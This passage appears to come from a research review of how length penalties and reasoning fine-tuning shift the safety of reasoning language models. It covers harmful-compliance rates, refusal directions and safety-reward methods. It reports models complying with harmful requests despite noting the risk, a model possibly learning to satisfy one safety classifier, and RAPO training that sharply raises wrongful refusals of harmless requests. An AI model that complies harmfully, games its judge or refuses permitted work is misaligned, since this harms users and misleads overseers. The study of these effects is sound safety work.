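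This account also explains why the damage was easy to repair. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the model's response with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut harmful compliance by 50% with no further training. Low-rank adaptation reduced the early damage but became less protective as the amount of data grew.

That last finding fits the earlier suggestion that Qwen3-4B's compliance hardly changed because its brevity training was short and used low-rank adaptation. If the harm comes from disturbed weights, a training run as long as L1's should do more of it, even with the same length penalty.

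### When reasoning gets longer and safety still falls

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to reason at greater length, which makes their training a useful contrast to a length penalty. They used up to 24,337 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning with long traces, which averaged about 2,400 tokens in the set for the smaller Qwen models. If safety could fall only when reasoning text is lost, this training should not have reduced it.

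| Model | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (two runs) | 7.0% | 6.3% and 4.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.0% | 30.7% |

Compliance with harmful requests roughly doubled in the two smaller Qwen models, and both increases are more than three standard errors. It fell in the other three models. Disturbance alone therefore can't explain the results either. Training damaged Ministral so badly that its AIME 2024 score dropped from 26% to 3%, but it complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than before.

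In the smaller Qwen models, most of the harmful responses included a marked-off chain of thought. Neither model wrote one before training. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote one for 46% of harmful requests and the 7-billion-parameter model for 60%. About 40% of these responses were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of those without a chain of thought. Some of this gap could reflect differences between the requests, since only some of them prompted a chain of thought. The 14-billion-parameter model almost never adopted the long format, which may be why it stayed safe.

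Zhu and colleagues also read the harmful responses that contained a chain of thought. The chain of thought explicitly mentioned safety or ethics in 67% of them, and presented the response as helping the user in more than 90%. In most of these cases the model had already written down the concern before it complied, so adding a sentence about safety would not have prevented the harmful response.

Probes of the models' internal states gave similar results. A simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy after the fine-tuning, but another classifier that tried to predict whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model detects harm but fails to act on it. The second result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the original 3-billion-parameter model refused over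 90% of these requests. Even before the fine-tuning, a classifier could have done only slightly better than always guessing refusal.

### Holding the refusal signal in place

If fine-tuning weakens refusal by shifting a model's internal states, preventing the shift should preserve refusal. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a method they call the safety-direction penalty. They first ran 520 harmful prompts through the original model, each once with a refusal and once with a compliant response. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two internal states to get a direction from compliance to refusal.

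They then fine-tuned the models on the same reasoning data with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = ordinary loss + 0.5 × average of d² over the chosen layers

Here d is how far the model's internal state has moved along the refusal direction, compared with the original model on the same text. The penalty doesn't directly restrict movement in other directions, so the model can still learn from the reasoning data. The fine-tuning included no safety examples.

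Harmful compliance returned to 10.0% in the 3-billion-parameter model and fell to 11.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly below its original level. Scores on graduate-level science questions were 2 to 4 points lower than in the original models, but most mathematics scores were about the same or higher.

The two models recovered in different ways. With the penalty, the smaller model wrote a chain of thought for every harmful request, up from 46%, but the share of those responses that were harmful fell from 42% to 10%. This is strong evidence that the harm came from a shifted internal state and not from whether the model wrote out its reasoning. The larger model became safer mainly by reasoning less often. Its use of the chain of thought fell from 60% to 18%, while the share of those responses that were harmful stayed about the same, at 42%.

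Successful repair in two models from one family is limited evidence, and Zhu and colleagues had to search for the right number of layers to penalise. Penalising seven layers of the smaller model barely helped because the shift persisted in later layers, so they extended the penalty to 14. In the larger model, going from five layers to nine undid most of the benefit. Nobody has yet applied this penalty while training a model for brevity, which would directly test the disturbed-weights explanation.

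### Reinforcement learning may do less damage

All the fine-tuning described so far trained models to imitate given text, but length penalties are normally used in reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* compared the two kinds of training on mathematics and code, without a length penalty. Across five sets of harmful requests, imitation training on reasoning traces raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 24.8 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2.

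The averages cover different starting models, but three of the trained models started from the same one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On the largest set, with 1,000 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 9.9%. The two models trained to imitate reasoning traces did so for 27.5% and 50.3%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning did so for 15.7%.

Reinforcement learning clearly did less harm to safety, but it still did some here. The rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is nearly four standard errors. This rise is hard to see in the overall average, partly because another starting model, which was specialised for mathematics and much less safe to begin with, improved a great deal.

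The paper also proves that safety stays the same under certain conditions. In the proof, the best possible model after training chooses a way of responding, r, with probability

p_new(r) = p_old(r) × e^(g(r)/β) ÷ Z

where g(r) is the chance that r earns the reward, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. On a harmful request, a mathematics reward gives nothing to any response, so g is zero throughout and the probabilities don't change.

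The proof, however, treats each request separately, as if a model could improve at mathematics without changing its behaviour elsewhere, whereas a real model uses the same weights for different tasks. The formula still helps in thinking about a length penalty. Suppose training makes the model behave as if short responses earned more reward on every request, including harmful ones. Safety would then rise or fall depending on whether the model's short responses were already safer than its long ones.

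Suppose half of a model's responses to a risky request are short, and 90% of the short responses and 50% of the long ones are safe, which makes 70% safe overall. If training raises the share of short responses to three-quarters, 80% would be safe. In a model whose short responses are less safe than its long ones, the same training would reduce safety.

Models can waver less and also become safer if training rewards safety directly. Jia and colleagues trained models this way with reinforcement learning and found that the models took fewer divergent paths during unsafe reasoning and settled on an outcome more decisively. The researchers attribute part of the safety gain to this change. A drop in reflective words therefore does not by itself show that a model has become less safe.

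### A change that shorter answers don't explain

The hint experiment on Qwen3-4B is the only one to directly estimate how much of a length penalty's effect on an unrelated task comes from a shift towards short answers. The mathematics problems used in training contained no hints, but the model cited hints as its reason more often after training. Under the strongest penalty, about 59% of that increase remained after accounting for shorter answers.

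The estimate rests on this calculation:

expected share = sum over lengths of (new frequency of that length × old share at that length)

Any rise beyond this expected share must come from changes among answers of the same length. The invented figures below show the calculation.

| | Frequency before | Frequency after | Share citing the hint, before | Share citing the hint, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
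| Short answers | 50% | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Long answers | 50% | 10% | 10% | 22% |

The overall share rises from 20% to 40%. If only the mix of lengths had changed and the share at each length had stayed the same, it would have risen to 28%. Length therefore explains 8 of the 20 percentage points, leaving 12, or 60% of the rise, unexplained.

The comparison was with Qwen3-4B before any reinforcement learning, so some of the 59% could come from the mathematics training. But among answers of similar length, versions trained with a stronger penalty cited the hint more often than those trained with a weaker one or none, which suggests that the penalty contributed. Length is an imperfect control, though, because short answers after training may be condensed versions of longer ones.

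To find a cause, the researchers looked for an internal direction for openness about the hint, but the one they found did not reliably steer the model. The correct mathematics traces also contained nothing that would obviously teach the model to be open.

This is good evidence that a length penalty on mathematics can change behaviour on an unrelated task by more than shorter answers alone would explain. It is little evidence of whether safety will improve or get worse. The change here was towards stating the real reason for an answer, which is not an obvious result of a low-effort habit.

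Nobody has published the same calculation for harmful requests, though it would help separate the explanations. Researchers would need to compare a penalised model with one given the same training without the penalty. They would also need to group responses by the length of the reasoning, not counting the final answer, because refusals are short. If compliance at each reasoning length stayed the same and only the mix of lengths changed, lost text would be the most likely cause. If compliance rose at the same reasoning length, a low-effort habit or disturbed weights would fit better. Telling the model to assess the request carefully could help distinguish those two, since an instruction should override a habit more easily than it makes up for disturbed weights.

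## Penalties designed to keep needed checks and safety reasoning

A plain length penalty penalizes a check that caught an error as much as a needlessly repeated calculation. Several research groups have tried to make the penalty more selective, either by reducing it on hard problems or by applying it to text that adds little. Others have added a reward for safe answers. The selective penalties have mostly kept accuracy close to its original level, but they depend on a known right answer, which a risky request lacks.

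### Easing the penalty on hard problems

Arora and Zanette's penalty standardises lengths within each problem, so it pushes about as hard on answers of 9,000 tokens as on answers of 300. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, dropped the standardising. Under their powered length penalty, a wrong answer scores 0 and a right answer scores

R = 1 + α ÷ length^γ

With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer of 400 tokens scores 1.20 and one of 10,000 tokens scores 1.04. Adding a 400-token check to the short answer lowers its score to 1.14, so the check raises the expected score only if it increases accuracy by a relative 5% or so, for example from 90% to 94.6%. For the long answer, an increase from 50% to 50.04% is enough. The penalty therefore almost disappears on hard problems, provided they are the ones that get long answers.

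Ling and colleagues trained two models on 3,200 school word problems from GSM8K. After training, only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K answers still had a marked thinking section. On MATH-500, 162 of 500 answers kept one, and on AIME 2024 all 30 did. So the model learned to reason at length mainly on hard problems, although it had trained only on easy ones.

The main results for the smaller model look better than they should because they use α at 2 for MATH-500 but α at 5 for the other two tests. With α at 5, accuracy on MATH-500 was 81.9%, slightly below the original model's 82.9%. With α at 2, the model improved on all three tests, so the method still works with a single setting, but the answers to GSM8K problems were 593 tokens long instead of 411. The designer also has to choose the penalty strength carefully, since the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.4% to 78.9% with α at 10.

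Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalised reflection directly. Their method, ARLCP, counts 13 words and phrases, including "wait", "check", "but" and "however". The reward is

R = correct × (1 − a₁·σ(z_words) − a₂·σ(z_length))

Both z values compare a response with the model's other correct answers to the same problem, as in Arora and Zanette's formula. The two weights always add up to 0.2. The weight on reflection, a₁, is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 of the listed words, 0.10 for one with 41 to 80, and 0.15 for one with more than 80.

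As the count rises, the formula penalizes reflection more and length less. The paper treats a high count as a sign of a hard problem, so the model can write more on hard problems but has less room to reconsider. This differs from the paper's description of the method as permitting more reasoning on such problems.

Adapting the weights also made little difference. In the smaller of the two main models, ARLCP raised average accuracy by 5.8 points and cut length by 53.1%. With both weights fixed at 0.1, accuracy rose by 5.5 points and length fell by 47.5%. With only a length penalty, accuracy rose by 1.4 points and length fell by 58.1%. Most of the accuracy advantage over a plain length penalty therefore came from counting reflective words.

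In one example, the original model wrote 9,713 tokens and 115 reflective words on a problem about infinite sums. The model trained with ARLCP reached the same answer in 1,479 tokens with eight reflective words, and still rechecked its steps once. As with JetBrains's word penalty, the count doesn't show how much useful checking was lost. The reflective words include "but" and "however", which often introduce a second thought about a request, such as "but this could help a stalker". A model that learned to avoid these words in mathematics might raise fewer such safety concerns.

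### Charging for text that adds little

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each part of a trace contributes. Its method, SWAP, divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measures, after each step, the probability that the model assigns to the known right answer. A step counts as progress if it raises this probability.

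A right answer incurs a charge only if it is longer than the median right answer to the same problem. With the strength used in the experiments, the total charge is

P = (length − median) ÷ median

The program splits the penalty P among the steps in proportion to e^(−g/τ), where g is the step's gain in log-probability and τ controls how strongly the split favours useful steps. For example, if the median length is 2,000 tokens and an answer has 3,000, P is 0.5. If that answer has three steps with gains of 2, 0 and 0, and τ is 1, the useful step gets a penalty of 0.03 and the other two get 0.23 each.

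This distinguishes corrections from confirmations, which a plain penalty can't do. In the earlier example of the hall with 24 rows of seats, the check that corrected 24 × 7 would make the right answer much more probable, so it would receive only a small penalty. A check that found the multiplication correct would barely change the probability and would receive nearly the full penalty.

Li and colleagues tested the scores by deleting one late step from each of 570 correct traces and having the model continue. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points when they deleted a high-scoring step, 5.5 points when they deleted a random step and 1.3 points when they deleted a low-scoring one. The low-scoring steps were therefore almost unnecessary in these traces. But the sample contained only traces that ended correctly, and a habit of checking helps mainly in traces that would otherwise have gone wrong.

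A simpler rule comes from Amazon. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, find the point where the right answer first appears and charge only for what follows. Leaving format aside, a right response scores

R = 1 − (tokens after the first right answer ÷ all tokens)

If the model first gives a wrong answer and then corrects it, the text before the correction costs nothing. That is much more generous to useful checks than a plain penalty, but the model still has to decide whether to check before it knows whether its answer is right. Let p be the chance that its first answer is right, f the share of wrong answers that a check would repair, and s the share of the trace that the check takes up. If the response ends as soon as an error is fixed, the check raises the average reward when

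(1 − p) × f > p × s

When a model is right 60% of the time, this rule keeps a check that takes up a fifth of the trace only if the check repairs at least 30% of the model's errors. When the model is right 90% of the time, the check would have to repair 180% of them, which is impossible. So, like a plain penalty, the rule removes long checks on problems the model usually gets right.

On one AIME problem, the original Qwen3-8B checked its answer seven times after reaching it, once by a different method. One trained version checked two or three times, and another didn't check at all. Rakotonirina and colleagues noticed that training reduced these independent checks and suggest that this may affect performance. Across seven tests, the version that made no checks on the AIME problem had an average accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 69.9% for the original, and its responses were 5,918 tokens long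 instead of 8,298. The same training cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 74.8% to 72.2% and its response length from 7,294 tokens to 4,372.

In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) use the dependencies between reasoning steps to decide which checks to delete. A separate language model turns each trace into a graph and labels every step as progress or review. A program then deletes a review step if fewer than two later steps build on it, or if it falls in the last tenth of the graph's depth. This rule would delete a late check even if it had caught an error. The reasoning model trains on the pruned traces, then on pairs of more and less redundant correct answers, and finally with a length penalty.

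### How much accuracy they kept

Four of the papers report results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the same two tests.

| Study | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 92.4% → 91.3% | 4,141 → 1,906 | 54.7% → 55.7% | 12,816 → 9,056 |
| Yu and colleagues (ARLCP) | 91.2% → 91.0% | 3,673 → 2,086 | 51.5% → 56.7% | 10,547 → 6,795 |
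| Li and colleagues (SWAP) | 93.0% → 93.6% | 3,743 → 1,573 | 52.3% → 56.5% | 10,579 → 4,708 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 89.2% → 88.8% | 3,065 → 2,080 | 42.7% → 42.1% | 12,723 → 7,244 |

The Amazon method gave a similar result on this model. Average accuracy over its seven tests rose from 50.3% to 50.7% as length fell from 6,272 tokens to 4,612.

Papers report AIME 2024 scores from 42.7% to 54.7% for the original model, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. As with *ThinkPrune* and *DLER*, gains from the extra mathematics training could also hide a loss caused by the penalty.

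SWAP provides the best-controlled test of a selective penalty. On Qwen3-14B, ordinary GRPO training reached an average accuracy of 77.4% with 6,975 tokens, and SWAP reached 77.6% with 4,324. This is good evidence that a selective penalty can remove over a third of the text without lowering average accuracy. Selectivity itself contributed less than the overall result suggests. In the smallest model, spreading the same penalty evenly over the steps gave 46.3% accuracy with 5,499 tokens, compared with 46.5% and 4,367 for SWAP.

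### A risky request has no answer key

All five designs need a known right answer at some point in training. The powered length penalty and ARLCP use it only to decide whether a response was right, so a developer could replace it with a safety judge's verdict. SWAP and the Amazon rule need the text of the answer, to measure its probability or find where it first appears. The phone-tracking question from earlier has many acceptable answers, each combining some help with some refusal.

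A developer could treat refusal as the right answer to plainly harmful requests, but this might work badly. If a model wrote "I should refuse" in its second sentence, the Amazon rule would penalise every later sentence, including the one that stated the policy. SWAP would probably penalise policy recall heavily too, because a model's decision to refuse is often predictable before it writes anything, so later steps add little to the probability of refusing.

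Answers also become shorter outside mathematics. The Amazon models trained only on mathematics, yet their answers to common-sense questions became 30–45% shorter. ARLCP shortened answers to general-knowledge questions by 41%. Accuracy held up in both cases, but these papers tested reasoning and knowledge, not responses to harmful requests. A penalty that keeps useful checks in mathematics could still remove useful safety reasoning, because the training does not measure what that reasoning contributes.

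### Adding safety to the reward

*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, a study from Argonne National Laboratory, used a safety classifier in place of the answer key. The researchers started from L1 models, which already followed requested lengths, and trained them for another 300 steps on prompts from the SafeChain dataset. Each prompt requested a reasoning length of up to 4,000 tokens. The reward combined the length term with Llama Guard 3's classification of the response as safe or unsafe.

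The resulting models gave safer answers than L1, and they were safer when the prompt allowed more reasoning, between 512 and 3,600 tokens. Since only the requested length changed and the weights stayed the same, this suggests that even a model trained for safety at every length is less safe when its reasoning has to be short.

The evidence is limited, though. The test had only 60 jailbreak prompts, with one response to each. At 512 tokens, 40% of responses were safe, with a standard error of about 6 points. Llama Guard 3 supplied the reward and also scored the test, so the models may have learned to satisfy that particular classifier. There was also no test of over-refusal, so the longer answers may have been safer only because the models refused more of everything.

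The same study also tested a way to save money without shortening the reasoning. Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 16 made the models produce tokens 45–50% faster but lowered the share of safe responses by 3 to 7 percentage points, or about two to four prompts out of 60. At 4 bits, the share of safe responses at 512 tokens fell from 40% to 10%.

Zeng and colleagues trained models on human and AI preferences. They took public datasets of paired responses and kept the pairs in which the better response was also shorter. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response in each pair. A short response counts as an improvement only when it is also better, so the method doesn't penalise length itself. The HarmBench accuracy in the table counts both safe responses to harmful prompts and proper answers to harmless ones.

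| Starting model | HarmBench accuracy | Average tokens on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% → 65.0% | 682 → 648 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.5% → 34.8% | 738 → 567 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 71.5% → 82.2% | 1,378 → 376 |

DPO shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 19.3% on reasoning tests and left its mathematics accuracy about the same. The model's HarmBench score fell by 3.8 points, but that is only about 1.1 standard errors and may be chance. L1 training had lowered the same model's score by ten points, but the comparison favors DPO because L1 shortened the HarmBench output by 19% and DPO by only 5%. DPO also used low-rank adaptation, which may itself have protected the model's refusals.

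The third model's 10.7-point gain is about 3.6 standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But that model's output also shrank by 73%, which could partly reflect more refusals, since refusals are short. Zeng and colleagues report only the combined accuracy for harmful and harmless prompts, so the gain could come from better judgement or, if most of the prompts are harmful, from more caution. They selected their pairs for quality and length, not for safety, so it is unclear why accuracy on this test improved.

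### Matching safety reasoning to the risk

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the safety reasoning itself. They argue that disguised requests need more safety reasoning. They prove that, in a simplified model where a request mixes one harmful idea with k harmless ones, the number of safety-related steps needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to k.

They also measured Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning on jailbreaks at three levels of complexity.

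| Complexity | Harmful compliance | Safety share of reasoning, refused | Safety share of reasoning, complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 55.1% | 27.2% |
| Medium | 36% | 41.9% | 18.7% |
| High | 58% | 24.8% | 6.4% |

Refusals contained proportionally more safety reasoning at every level, as the theory predicts. But the decision to refuse could instead cause the safety reasoning, since a model that is already going to refuse has more reason to write about harm than one that is going to comply, which uses its tokens on the task.

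RAPO training begins with fine-tuning that teaches the model to open its reasoning with a safety paragraph. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model with the sum of two scores from a language-model judge. The first is +1 if the final response is appropriate (a refusal for a harmful request, help for a harmless one) and −1 if it isn't. The second is +1 if the amount of analysis in the safety paragraph fits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if the paragraph contains no safety reasoning. The model therefore scores higher when it assesses plain requests briefly and disguised ones at greater length.

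On the WildJailbreak test, harmful compliance fell from 62.3% to 7.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 68.7% to 5.6% in a small model distilled from R1. Qwen3-8B also answered fewer of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 99.2% to 90.4%. Its wrongful refusals therefore rose from under 1% to nearly 10%, although Wei and colleagues describe the result as solid.

Their own experiments also raise doubts about how much the matching matters. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's harmful compliance on WildJailbreak when parts of the training are removed.

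| Training | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Opening safety paragraph only | 36.1% |
| Plus reward for matching the risk | 34.4% |
| Plus reward for the final response | 22.3% |
| Plus both rewards | 15.8% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone achieved almost nothing beyond the fine-tuning. It helped only when combined with a reward for the decision. This model became much safer even though, at the end of training, the judge rated only 22% of its safety paragraphs as matching the risk and most of the rest as too shallow.

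### Safer decisions without much more deliberation

Ri and colleagues tested RAPO and other safety methods on their harmful prompts, most of which were disguised, and on a separate set of harmless ones. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7%, but it also raised over-refusal, the share of harmless requests refused, from 21.2% to 49.9%. That is far more over-refusal than the Qwen models had shown on XSTest, and too much for a general assistant.

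RAPO made this model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but also made it refuse far too readily. Before training, it refused 29.4% of harmful prompts and 21.2% of harmless ones, a gap of about 8 points. After training, it refused 82.3% and 49.9%, a gap of about 32 points. In a standard statistical model of yes-or-no decisions, greater caution alone could have widened the gap to only about 10 points.

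The broader test covered methods that intervene while a model is answering and methods that retrain it. The interventions either had little effect or reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal, and they weakened the models' few signs of real deliberation. Retraining changed behaviour more, but in the same direction. No family of methods reliably gave the written reasoning more influence over the decision.

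That last result may have another explanation in RAPO's case. RAPO teaches a model to assess the request in its opening paragraph, so the model could reach a sound decision there that later reasoning doesn't need to change. Researchers could test whether the model instead decides before any reasoning by deleting or altering the opening paragraph and checking whether it still refuses. If it does, a length penalty could remove the paragraph with little harm, but if it doesn't, the paragraph would be among the most important parts of the reasoning to keep.
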